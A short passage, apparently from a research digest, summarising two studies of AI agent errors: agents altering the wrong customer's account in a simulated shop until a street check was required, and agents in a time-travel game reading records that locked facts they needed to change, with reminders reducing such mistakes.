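Zhao and colleagues also added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. When the search returned only the wrong customer, earlier agents changed that person's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. Requiring the customer's street before showing any account prevented these errors, as long as the customer knew the street and told the truth. With this requirement, agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one such customer.

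The usual advice to look before acting can fail when looking itself does harm, as when an agent opens a link that works only once. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tests this with a game in which an agent reads records and then travels back in time to change events, but can't change anything it has read about. In a quarter to three quarters of games, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and three smaller models read a record that locked the fact they needed to change. For every model except GPT-4o mini, the oldest, a one-sentence reminder in the rules prevented a third to a half of these mistakes, and repeating it on every record prevented most of them.
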